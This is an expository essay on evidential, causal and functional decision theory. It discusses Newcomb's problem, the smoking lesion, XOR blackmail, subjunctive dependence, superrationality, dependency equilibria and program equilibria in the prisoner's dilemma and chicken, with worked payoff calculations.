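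EDT and FDT can therefore disagree even in problems that involve a predictor. Suppose that the clear box in Newcomb's problem holds $600,000 instead of $1,000. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, but it simulates only half of the people it meets and forecasts the rest from their school records. The agent doesn't know which method it used on her. According to EDT, her expected payoff is $990,000 if she takes one box and $610,000 if she takes both, so she should take one. According to FDT, her decision affects the forecast only if the predictor simulated her, so taking one box raises the probability of the million by 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. That increase is worth $490,000, which is less than the $600,000 in the clear box, so she should take both.

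### The smoking lesion

The standard test of these distinctions is a medical case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Skyrms. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives them a 99 per cent chance of a fatal cancer. People without the lesion have a 1 per cent chance, and smoking itself does no harm. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose also that people smoke if and only if they have the lesion, and that she initially thinks she is 50 per cent likely to have it.

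| Theory | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| FDT | $500,500 | $500,000 |

EDT gives the same figures as in Newcomb's problem, because the payoffs and conditional probabilities are the same. CDT keeps the probability of the lesion at one half, which gives the agent a 50 per cent chance of avoiding cancer whatever she does, so smoking is worth an extra $1,000. Under FDT smoking is worth only an extra $500. The lesion changes her desires and therefore her decision function. She is evaluating the function she would have with the lesion, and there is only a 50 per cent chance that this function controls her.

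Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and refrain. Yudkowsky disputed this with a thought experiment about two contracts. A follower of CDT would sign a contract binding her to take one box if she could do so before the predictor makes its forecast, but she would reject a contract binding her not to smoke, even if she could sign it before the cancer spreads. The two problems must therefore differ in some way that matters to a decision. A causal theorist can reply that the difference need not remain once the predictor has made its forecast.

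The smoking lesion is also an unfair test of EDT. In a population where everyone follows EDT and believes the story, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. The agent's probabilities can be accurate only if she lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know that they do.

### The tickle defence

She must also be unaware of her own desires, but according to the tickle defence, a reflective agent would know them. If she notices that she longs for a cigarette, she can be sure that she has the lesion, and her chance of cancer is 99 per cent whether or not she smokes. Under EDT, smoking is then worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so she should smoke.

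In *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, Vassend (2022) explains the defence with a causal graph. The craving lies on the path from the gene or lesion to smoking, so holding it fixed removes the correlation, just as holding the lesion fixed would. Vassend thinks that followers of EDT who reason this way are in effect imitating causal reasoning. They can reply that the agent needs only a fact about frequencies, namely that among people with the craving, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers.

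Newcomb's problem is harder for the defence, since there is no obvious craving for the agent to notice. Eells extended the defence by arguing that EDT recommends taking both boxes to an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires. Jeffrey gave a similar argument about the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. But neither showed that someone who deliberates by the standards of EDT would arrive at that state.

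### Huttegger's model of deliberation

Skyrms tried to model the process and found that she might not. EDT values one box above both by $1,000,000 × the gap − $1,000, where the gap is her probability that the million is there if she takes one box minus her probability that it is there if she takes both. The options are therefore equally good when the gap is 0.001. Skyrms assumed that she gradually leans towards whichever option currently looks better, and that the gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

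Suppose she starts undecided, with a gap of 0.98. One box looks far better, so she leans towards it. As she grows more certain of taking one box, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 she has no reason to lean further. If she became any surer, taking both would look better and she would lean back. She therefore stops short of certainty, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms puts it. If the gap is proportional to the product of her probabilities for the two choices, for example, she stops when she is about 99.97 per cent sure of taking one box.

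In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) changes the second assumption. In his model the gap shrinks because the agent is learning about her own inclinations, and it keeps shrinking even when the two options look equally good. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001, and she then becomes certain that she will take both. Huttegger changes the assumption because he thinks she has more to learn as long as her act is correlated with the contents of the box, so she should keep deliberating.

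His model shows that evidential deliberation can lead an agent to take both boxes, if deliberating eventually makes the act uninformative. Lewis had objected that this describes only an agent with full self-knowledge, and that a decision theory should also guide people who can't tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that CDT idealises too, since few people could list every relevant causal relationship, and that a fair comparison uses the best version of each theory.

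The exception is an agent who believes that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides, and who may therefore take one box. Huttegger says that she does not see herself as acting "with integrity", by which he means choosing based only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. His claim is more modest than Frank Ramsey's, which is that a person's present choice is never evidence for her about the past.

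An evidential theorist who favours one-boxing can still object to where the deliberation ends. In one natural version of the model, the agent ends up certain that she will take both boxes and that the million is not there. Taking both boxes is then no longer bad news, but only because she already received the bad news while deliberating. At each moment she compares the two acts, but never the states of mind in which her deliberation might end.

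### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case, XOR blackmail, in which they think the tickle defence gives EDT no help at all. A homeowner has heard a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor then sends her a letter demanding $1,000. The letter explains that the predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true:

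- She has no termites, and she will pay.
- She has termites, and she will not pay.

If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites, so under EDT the expected value of paying is −$1,000 and that of refusing is −$1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying has no effect on whether she has termites. CDT recommends refusing for that reason. FDT also recommends refusing, because a different output of her decision function would change whether the letter came but not whether she had termites.

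The correlation here does not come from any of the four sources in the table. Whether people pay has nothing to do with termites among homeowners in general, but the predictor has selected who gets a letter in such a way that the two go together among recipients. Knowing her own desires doesn't help the homeowner, because the predictor never makes a mistake, so any doubt about whether she will pay is also a doubt about the termites. (If the predictor read only her inclinations, and she might act against them by accident, knowing them would tell her whether she had termites and EDT would let her refuse.)

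An evidential theorist can avoid paying by evaluating policies before the letter arrives. If 1 per cent of houses have termites, the expected loss is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 under a policy of paying and $10,000 under a policy of refusing. This updateless version of EDT therefore handles the case correctly without any special notion of dependence.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT does need such a notion, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with calculators. Someone who sees one calculator add 6288 and 1048 and show 7336 can be fairly sure that any other working calculator will show 7336 for the same sum. She can't be certain, because she might have misread the display or a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. They say that the behaviour of both calculators "subjunctively depends" on the function they compute.

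Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, so to rule out a common cause, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would match even though neither machine influenced the other and no single event explained both.

They also distinguish subjunctive dependence from causation and coincidence. Suppose a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the output had been different. Causal dependence is therefore a special case of subjunctive dependence. Her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, so the colours do not depend on each other causally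 or subjunctively.

A follower of FDT treats her own way of deciding as another such function. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is, or on whether it exists apart from the systems that compute it.

### Supposing the impossible

The main difficulty with FDT is that it relies on impossible suppositions, like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Schwarz (2018) objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that nobody has a good model of how to suppose such things, an objection he had already made as a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper.

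Mathematicians suppose a falsehood when they prove something by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime number and derive consequences until they reach an absurdity. But every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

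To avoid this, she has to refuse to draw some conclusions, which makes her probabilities incoherent. She needs to stay certain of elementary arithmetic to calculate anything, but some elementary facts entail that the function does not have the output she is supposing. She is therefore certain of those facts and also of something they rule out. Joyce's representation theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under a supposition, so Schwarz doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that it applies to FDT. If he is right, a follower of FDT can still multiply probabilities by utilities and add up the results, but she can't use Joyce's theorem to justify doing so.

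Schwarz finds that blackmail cases raise a second obstacle to using Joyce's theorem. Suppose that someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and that the blackmailer approaches only people he expects to pay. If FDT recommends refusing, its followers will probably never get a demand and so never refuse one. Supposing that FDT recommends an act is therefore different from supposing that the agent performs it, and the theorem is about supposing that the agent performs it.

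Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of an account of such suppositions, but they called the problem "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only to answer questions such as how a predictor's forecast would change if her decision procedure gave a different answer. People already do this tolerably well without a general theory of the impossible.

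The comparison with mathematicians works best for an agent who has not yet decided, because she doesn't know her function's output, just as they don't know whether the conjecture is true. But asking what else is likely if the conjecture turns out to be false is conditioning on an unknown fact. Some functional decision theorists hope to develop an evidential version of FDT along these lines, although nobody has defined the necessary probabilities for outputs that the function does not in fact produce. The comparison fits less well once the agent has worked out that FDT recommends one box. To explain why she should not then take the extra $1,000, she has to suppose something she knows to be false.

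### How far does the supposition spread?

A supposition about a function also applies to every instance of that function, wherever and whenever it occurs. In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

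Suppose his life would be worth 100 to him without children and 60 with them, and never existing would be worth 0. Suppose also that if FDT recommended having no children, there would be a 50 per cent chance that he never existed. Under FDT, having children is then worth 60 and not having them is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. So FDT recommends that he have children and be miserable, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. CDT recommends that he have no children.

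A commenter on Schwarz's post, artifax, objected that the case is impossible. If each father's choice had to match his son's, every earlier ancestor would have faced the same problem, in an infinite regress. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be only probable, and that he could see no statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. A more consistent defence of FDT would accept the recommendation, since leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent also means giving something up for the sake of an event that has already happened.

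Another reader pointed Schwarz to a defence of FDT in blackmail cases by dxu, a contributor to the forum LessWrong. dxu argues that a person who receives a blackmail demand can't assume she is real, because she might be a hypothetical version of herself whose reaction the blackmailer is considering. If she refuses, she is probably hypothetical. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself. The defence is weak if the blackmailer is just a good judge of character, but stronger if he predicts people by running detailed simulations of them, since a simulated person might have the same evidence as a real one.

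### When do two systems compute the same function?

Even if we could reason about impossible outputs, we would need to know which events depend on a given function, and it is often unclear whether two physical systems compute the same one. Suppose one calculator adds correctly and another does so only up to 9999, then starts again from zero. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, but for 6288 + 5048 the first shows 11336 and the second shows 1336. If computing the same function means agreeing on every input, the two machines compute different functions, and neither depends on the other's function even when their outputs match. If it means agreeing on the present input, then a broken calculator that always shows 7336 also computes the same function when given the first sum, even though its display would not change if that sum had a different answer.

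The same problem arises with people. Two friends may both keep a promise, one because she has thought about what would happen if everyone broke promises and the other out of habit. They act the same way here but would act differently in other cases. EDT requires only the probability that one friend will keep the promise given that the other does, while FDT requires knowing how much of this correlation is due to shared reasoning and how much to a similar upbringing.

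Yudkowsky and Soares allow for partial dependence, saying that a predictor's imperfect model of the agent weakens the connection without eliminating it. But they have no general way to work out which events depend on a function, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, FDT. Its advice is clear for identical programs but much less clear for agents that are only similar.

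### Two ways to change a policy

Schwarz suggests that the agent could avoid impossible suppositions by supposing something contingent, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar idea, in which the agent imagines deciding by a different function. They objected that a predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, so she would also have to imagine that function behaving differently inside the predictor's model.

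This objection is not convincing if the predictor has examined her. If she had been a different kind of agent, the predictor would have noticed, for ordinary causal reasons. But a twin has not examined her, so the twin's choice may stay the same under the contingent supposition.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes the difference precise with two programs in a prisoner's dilemma. They have identical source code, which a computer compiles separately for each of them. A compiled program contains a policy, which determines what the program does. "Changing my policy" can then mean two things:

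- A physical intervention changes the result of compiling the agent's own copy. The source code is a common cause of the two policies, so the twin's policy stays the same.
- A logical intervention changes what this source code compiles into wherever anyone compiles it. The twin's policy changes too.

The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and c is the agent's probability that her twin will cooperate.

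| Intervention on the policy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 3c | 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c |
| Logical | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better by 1 + c under the physical intervention, whatever c is, while cooperating is better by 2 under the logical one. Both rows use the same utilities, observations and scoring rule, and in both the agent evaluates a policy instead of a single act. So what would happen if her policy were different depends on whether the change is physical or logical.

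The physical reading has the advantage of describing a change an engineer could make, by altering one compiled program and leaving the other alone. No engineer could change what a piece of code compiles into everywhere without changing the code or the compiler. But an engineer could edit the source code before compiling it, which would change both policies by ordinary causation. A causal theorist can therefore agree that it would be good to write a program that cooperates with its copies, but she denies that a program already running should choose as though it were writing its own code.

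A defender of the logical reading will answer that the physical reading describes a situation the agent knows she is not in. Nobody has altered her twin, and if her reasoning leads her to defect, the twin's reasoning will lead it to defect too. The causal theorist accepts this as a prediction but does not think it settles what the agent should hold fixed when she compares her options.

### Whether the agent controls her twin

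Some people who would cooperate with a perfect duplicate say that an agent controls what her duplicate does. This is a stronger claim than saying that her choice is evidence of what the duplicate will choose. In Leslie's example, a man can get a distant bird killed by throwing a stone here, because his double throws one too. However hard he tries, he can't throw the stone while his double keeps still.

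The best argument for calling this control appeals to determinism. If the past and the laws of nature settle everything, they settle whether he raises his own arm. Most philosophers think he can still control his arm, because its movement depends on his decision. The movement of his double's arm depends on his decision just as reliably.

But control usually runs in one direction, as when a driver controls her car, whereas the double has exactly as much control over Leslie's man as the man has over him. Control also usually lets someone change one thing while leaving others alone, but the man can't make his double do anything without doing it himself. The argument from determinism also proves too much unless we restrict it. If a reliable connection between a decision and an event were enough for control, a smoker could control whether she was born with a lesion.

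A follower of FDT can rule out the lesion by requiring subjunctive dependence, but then "control" is only another name for that dependence, which FDT already takes into account. A follower of EDT doesn't need the word, since she cooperates because cooperating is good news. The word is also misleading when the other agent is similar but not identical, since an agent doesn't control a stranger who happens to agree with her four times out of five. "Dependence" is the safer term because it doesn't suggest that the agent acts on her twin.

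### Betting on the past

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment develops a different proposal from the link between determinism and choice, starting with a bet devised by Ahmed. An agent can raise her arm or leave it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together guarantee that she leaves it down.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
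| Raise arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave arm down | $1 | −$10 |

The agent is certain that determinism is true, so she knows that P is true if and only if she leaves her arm down. Raising it will lose her $1 and leaving it down will win her $1, so EDT recommends leaving it down. But she can't affect yesterday's state or the laws, so CDT uses the same probability of P for both acts, and the expected value of raising her arm comes out $9 higher.

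A causal theorist might respond that when the agent supposes that she raises her arm, she should hold the laws fixed and let the past be slightly different. That gives the right answer here, because P concerns the past and so is no longer fixed. But Kment describes a second bet with the same payoffs, on whether the laws would guarantee that she leaves her arm down given the state that the universe was actually in yesterday. That claim stays fixed under this supposition, so according to this version of CDT she should again raise her arm, and she loses $1.

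According to Kment, CDT goes wrong by considering combinations that can't occur. He agrees that the agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect, but adds that she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. This amounts to following EDT if the unaffected facts determine her act, and CDT if they don't. In his view, she should take a weighted average of the two evaluations, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that the unaffected facts determine her act.

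The proposal explains why betting against one's own act is foolish without treating every correlation as a reason. If the two programs run on deterministic computers, and each is certain that its code and inputs determine its choice, then under Kment's rule they should follow EDT and cooperate.

However, even a small weight on determinism can change the recommendation. Suppose an agent takes a weighted average of the EDT and CDT figures for the original version of Newcomb's problem, giving EDT the same weight for both options. EDT favours taking one box by $979,000, and CDT favours taking both by $1,000. Taking one box has the higher average if the weight on EDT is more than about 0.1 per cent. Kment accepts that his account disagrees with orthodox CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and he rejects the principle that an agent should always prefer a causally dominant act.

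Causal theorists may find this unacceptable, because it implies that two people could face the same boxes and the same 99 per cent accurate predictor, yet one of them should leave the $1,000 only because she takes determinism a little more seriously. Kment can reply that the two disagree about which combinations of act and box contents are possible, and that this is relevant to what each can expect to get. But the predictor's record is the same for both, and someone who thinks that record is a reason to take one box will not see why it should matter whether the forecasts succeed through strict laws or very high chances.

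## Games between players whose choices are correlated

Many people have had to decide whether to cooperate with someone who thinks much as they do, though few will ever face a predictor with two boxes. Lewis made this point to people who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too far-fetched to matter. He wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life", and that each is two Newcomb problems side by side, one per prisoner. Steven Brams had already described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" Newcomb problem in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975).

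In Lewis's view, nobody has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on a process whose result could be used to predict the agent's choice, such as the decision of someone who resembles the agent.

When the players in a prisoner's dilemma are very different, or are both likely to choose at random, EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, argues that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. He adds that only some Newcomb problems are prisoner's dilemmas, because the predictor would also need preferences, and would have to prefer correctly predicting one box to correctly predicting two.

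### How similar the players must be

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let p be the probability that the other player matches whichever choice the agent makes. EDT values her options as follows:

- Cooperate: p × 3 + (1 − p) × 0 = 3p
- Defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when 7p is more than 5, which means p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 80 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8. At 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

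This is much higher than Lewis's 50.05 per cent because the stakes are different. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating against a defector. The threshold is then:

(T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

With Lewis's sums of money, this is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000, or 50.05 per cent. Each prisoner stands to gain a thousand times as much from the other's choice as from taking the money in front of him, so even a slight correlation matters.

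A single probability of a match is enough only if a match is equally likely whatever the agent does. Suppose she thinks the other player is 90 per cent likely to cooperate if she does, and 45 per cent likely to cooperate if she defects. The probability of a match is then 90 per cent if she cooperates and 55 per cent if she defects. The average, 72.5 per cent, is above 5/7 (about 71.4 per cent), but EDT recommends defecting, because cooperating has an expected value of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting has an expected value of 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 1 = 2.8.

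CDT does not use p. As with the two compiled programs, defecting is better under CDT by 1 + c, where c is the probability that the other player will cooperate. This holds even when p is 1. A CDT agent who is certain that her twin will match her expects both of them to defect, so she sets c to 0 and values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 0.

Under FDT, the agent needs to know why the choices match. Suppose that of every 100 people she might be playing, 30 use the same decision function as she does, 30 match her because they had the same upbringing, and 40 toss a coin. The probability of a match is 80 per cent, so EDT recommends cooperating. But only the first 30 would choose differently if her function had a different output. If she thinks the other 70 are equally likely to cooperate or defect, the probability that her opponent cooperates would be 65 per cent if she cooperated and 35 per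 cent if she defected. Cooperating is then worth 1.95 and defecting 2.4, so FDT recommends defecting. It would recommend cooperating if at least 43 of the 100 shared her function.

Two players who share a decision function may still choose differently. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, points out that a decision function is certain to give the same output only when it gets the same input. If that output is "toss a coin", two copies can still act differently.

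### Superrationality

In the usual definitions of equilibrium, a player considers changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter proposed dropping this assumption for symmetric games, in which all the players have the same options and the same payoffs. He called the resulting way of thinking superrationality. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, sets out the argument:

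1. If reasoning alone determines what to do, all ideally rational players will reach the same answer.
2. They will therefore all do the same thing, so only outcomes on the diagonal of the payoff table are possible.
3. Each should choose the action that leads to the best of those outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the diagonal outcomes are joint cooperation, worth 3 to each player, and joint defection, worth 1. Superrational players therefore cooperate. They don't need to calculate an expectation, since each is certain that the other will reason as she does.

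A causal theorist can accept the first two steps. She thinks defection is the only rational choice, so she expects ideally rational players to defect. The third step requires a player to treat her own choice as settling what every rational player does. A follower of EDT can do this because her choice is evidence about the others' choices, and a follower of FDT can do it because all the players use the same decision function. Superrationality therefore relies on one of the disputed supposition rules and can't be used to defend that rule.

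The argument also requires more confidence than real players usually have. If a player is only 70 per cent sure that the other player will match her choice, she is below the threshold of 5/7, so defecting has the higher expected value even under EDT.

### Perfect prediction without symmetry

When players have different options, they can't reason that everyone will do the same thing. Fourny extends superrationality to such games by making two assumptions about what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. Everyone would still have been rational, and everyone would still have correctly predicted the outcome. He calls the result a perfectly transparent equilibrium, and finds it by eliminating outcomes:

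1. Work out the highest payoff that each player can guarantee herself.
2. Remove every outcome that gives some player less than this.
3. Repeat, counting only the outcomes that remain, until nothing more can be removed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself a payoff of at least 1 by defecting, which rules out the two outcomes in which someone gets 0. Cooperating then guarantees 3, which rules out joint defection and leaves only joint cooperation.

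The second round is the controversial one. A player who foresees joint defection asks what would have happened if she had cooperated. Fourny argues that she would not then have got 0, because a rational player who foresaw getting 0 would have defected. So the other player would have cooperated too, and she would have got 3. A causal theorist would say instead that if she had cooperated, the other player would still have defected, and she would have been irrational. Fourny rules this out only by assuming that she would have been rational whatever she did.

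His method gives more surprising results when the game is not symmetric. In the following example, the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Centre | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

The only Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is bottom and right, which pays the row player 5 and the column player 6. Fourny instead eliminates, in rounds, the outcomes that pay either player less than they can guarantee. In the first round, the row player can guarantee 5 by choosing bottom and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing right, so only (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) survive. In the second round, the row player can guarantee 6 by choosing top and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing left. This leaves (6, 8), which is better for both than the Nash equilibrium. The row player could get 7 by switching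 to bottom if the column player still chose left, but Fourny assumes that the column player would have foreseen the switch.

The method uses only the order of the payoffs, and each round compares worst cases instead of averages. Fourny proves that a game without ties has at most one perfectly transparent equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for every player. But some games have none. He tested about 12 million games with three options per player, and about 9 million had one.

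Much less follows if players can't predict each other perfectly. Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass studied players who think that others might respond to a change of strategy but don't know how. As Fourny explains, such a player can reject a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating might bring 0 or 3 and defecting might bring 1 or 5, so she can't reject either. Cooperation therefore becomes permissible once players stop assuming that the other's choice is fixed, but it is compulsory only if they predict each other perfectly.

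### Equilibria with correlated beliefs

*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) allows players to be uncertain about each other. It starts with a probability distribution over all combinations of the players' acts, in which their choices may be correlated. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if each act with a positive probability has the highest expected utility for the player, conditional on her doing it. The players therefore maximise expected utility as EDT recommends. As in Crawford's equilibrium in beliefs, they don't have to randomise.

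Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma and share these beliefs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Ann defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Given that Ann cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 5/7, so her expected payoff is 15/7. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 2/7, and her expected payoff is again 15/7. The same is true for Bob, so both options are equally good for both players and this is a dependency equilibrium. The probability of a match, 5/7, is exactly at the EDT threshold.

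Joint cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium. If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob cooperates given that Ann defects is undefined, so Spohn considers a series of distributions that give every outcome a positive probability and approach certain cooperation. For example, joint cooperation might have a probability of 0.989, joint defection 0.009 and the other two outcomes 0.001 each. Ann's expected payoff is then about 3 if she cooperates and 1.4 if she defects. Cooperating remains better as the three small probabilities shrink to zero in the same proportions.

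In a correlated equilibrium, by contrast, a player compares her options using the same probabilities for both, so only joint defection qualifies.

Spohn had the idea 24 years before his 2007 paper but put it aside because he doubted that it made sense. He returned to it because of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under the standard theory, fully rational players who know the number of rounds defect in every round, and Spohn considers this a refutation of the theory.

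Spohn's alternative, dependency equilibrium, has the opposite problem of allowing too many outcomes. Joint defection still qualifies, as every Nash equilibrium does. He also proves that any definite outcome qualifies if both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. So he shows that cooperation is rational for players with suitable beliefs, but not that rational players will have those beliefs.

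Spohn says the correlation can come from a common cause, even though it might look like a causal loop in which each choice influences the other. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later and more technical paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two criminals who have worked together for years. They have had time to form connected ways of thinking, which they need not give up when the police put them in separate cells.

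Causal theorists accept that a common cause could explain the correlation, but they deny that the correlation gives the prisoners a reason to cooperate. Spohn suggests that players can either maintain the connection between their choices and cooperate, or break it and defect. A causal theorist will ask why a prisoner who can break the connection shouldn't do so, since he would still do better by defecting.

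Ali al-Nowaihi and Sanjit Dhami proposed a similar idea, the evidential equilibrium, in 2015. Each player has her own beliefs about what the other will do given each of her possible choices, and maximises her expected payoff given those beliefs. In a consistent evidential equilibrium, she also correctly predicts the other's actual choice. Joint cooperation is a consistent evidential equilibrium if each player is sure that the other will cooperate if she does, and thinks he is less than 50 per cent likely to cooperate if she defects. Cooperating is then worth 3 to her, and defecting less than 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

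Spohn and colleagues consider al-Nowaihi and Dhami's theory the closest relative of their own, but they think that fully rational players can reason from their own choices to other people's. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami treat such reasoning as a psychological bias, so their theory could explain why people cooperate without implying that they should.

### Programs that read each other

Players can also get the benefits of cooperation without treating their choices as evidence. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a computer program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives a standard example, credited to McAfee, of a program that cooperates if the other program's code is the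 same as its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose Bob has submitted this program. If Ann submits it too, both programs cooperate and she gets 3. If she submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Submitting the same program is therefore her best response, and by the same reasoning it is Bob's. CDT recommends it because what Ann submits causes what Bob's program does. The players don't have to be alike, and might have chosen the program for different reasons.

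This program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. Other designs avoid this problem. One cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Another usually simulates its opponent and copies what it does, but occasionally cooperates without simulating, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

According to Fourny, program equilibria can produce any outcome that gives each player at least what she could guarantee herself. In the prisoner's dilemma, these outcomes include joint defection. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Ann can do no better than to submit one that also defects.

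Program equilibrium also does not help twins who cannot submit or read programs. If they follow CDT, they still defect. A commenter on DiGiovanni's post, interstice, argued that this is a drawback of CDT, because its followers would want to commit in advance to behaving more like followers of an acausal theory. DiGiovanni replied that they would want this only where the commitment could influence how others treated them. A twin who is never observed gains nothing causally from such a commitment.

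### Is the correlation strong enough?

DiGiovanni also doubts that correlations between separate agents often matter. Two people might both accept EDT but describe their situation differently, notice different evidence and take different shortcuts in their reasoning. One person's conclusion may then be only weak evidence of the other's. According to the tickle defence, it may be even weaker evidence once the first person knows her own motives.

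Soares has argued that such problems are common because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. For example, someone's face might show that she is untrustworthy, so that the people who betray others are also the people others don't trust. DiGiovanni thinks the telltale expression comes from seriously considering a betrayal. By the time she decides, she knows she has considered it, so going through with it gives her no further evidence about what her face showed.

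His explanation is plausible for facial expressions, but less so for twins. Twins are connected by how they reason from the same considerations to a decision, and neither knows what she will decide until she has finished deliberating. The difficulty is that few people ever play against a twin.

A weaker correlation may be enough for EDT to recommend cooperating when there are more players. Suppose 20 people each choose between keeping $5 and giving $2 to each of the other 19. Each person gets $38 if everyone gives and $5 if everyone keeps the money. EDT recommends giving if an agent's choice to give raises the probability that each of the others gives by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. With 1,001 people, the threshold falls to a quarter of a point. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is 43 points if the players' choices are equally likely to match whether the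 agent cooperates or defects.

This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it. Someone who knows her own reasons may learn nothing more about strangers from her choice. The gap is then zero, which is not enough however many strangers there are.

### Agreeing on the terms

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players would like to move from joint defection to joint cooperation. DiGiovanni thinks that discussions of acausal cooperation concentrate too much on this kind of problem. In chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves. With the payoffs 7, 6, 2 and 0, the solution concepts differ more than they did in the prisoner's dilemma:

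| Solution concept | Players' beliefs | Do they maximise an expectation? | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superrationality | all rational players reach the same answer | no, they compare certain outcomes | both cooperate | both swerve |
| Perfect prediction | everyone would foresee any change and stay rational | no, they compare worst cases | both cooperate | no solution |
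| Dependency equilibrium | one joint distribution, possibly with correlations | yes, conditional on their own acts | both cooperate, both defect, or mixtures | both swerve, only one swerves, or mixtures |
| Evidential equilibrium | each has her own beliefs about how the choices go together | yes, conditional on their own acts | depends on those beliefs | depends on those beliefs |
| Program equilibrium | the programs can read each other | yes, in the ordinary way | both cooperate or both defect | anything except a crash |

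Fourny's method fails in chicken because it removes every outcome. Swerving guarantees a driver at least 2, which rules out a crash. Going straight then guarantees 7, since the other driver swerves in the only remaining outcome where a driver goes straight. No outcome gives both drivers 7, so none survives the second round.

Some games, unlike Chicken, have no obvious compromise. Suppose Ann and Bob can share 100 hours on a machine, which would earn Ann $3 an hour and Bob $1. Each writes down how many hours they want, and if the total is more than 100, neither gets any. Both are sure the other will ask for a fair share. But Ann thinks a fair division gives them equal hours, and Bob thinks it gives them equal earnings. She asks for 50 hours and he asks for 75, so both get nothing. They may follow the same decision theory and be equally willing to compromise, but that doesn't settle which compromise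 to choose.

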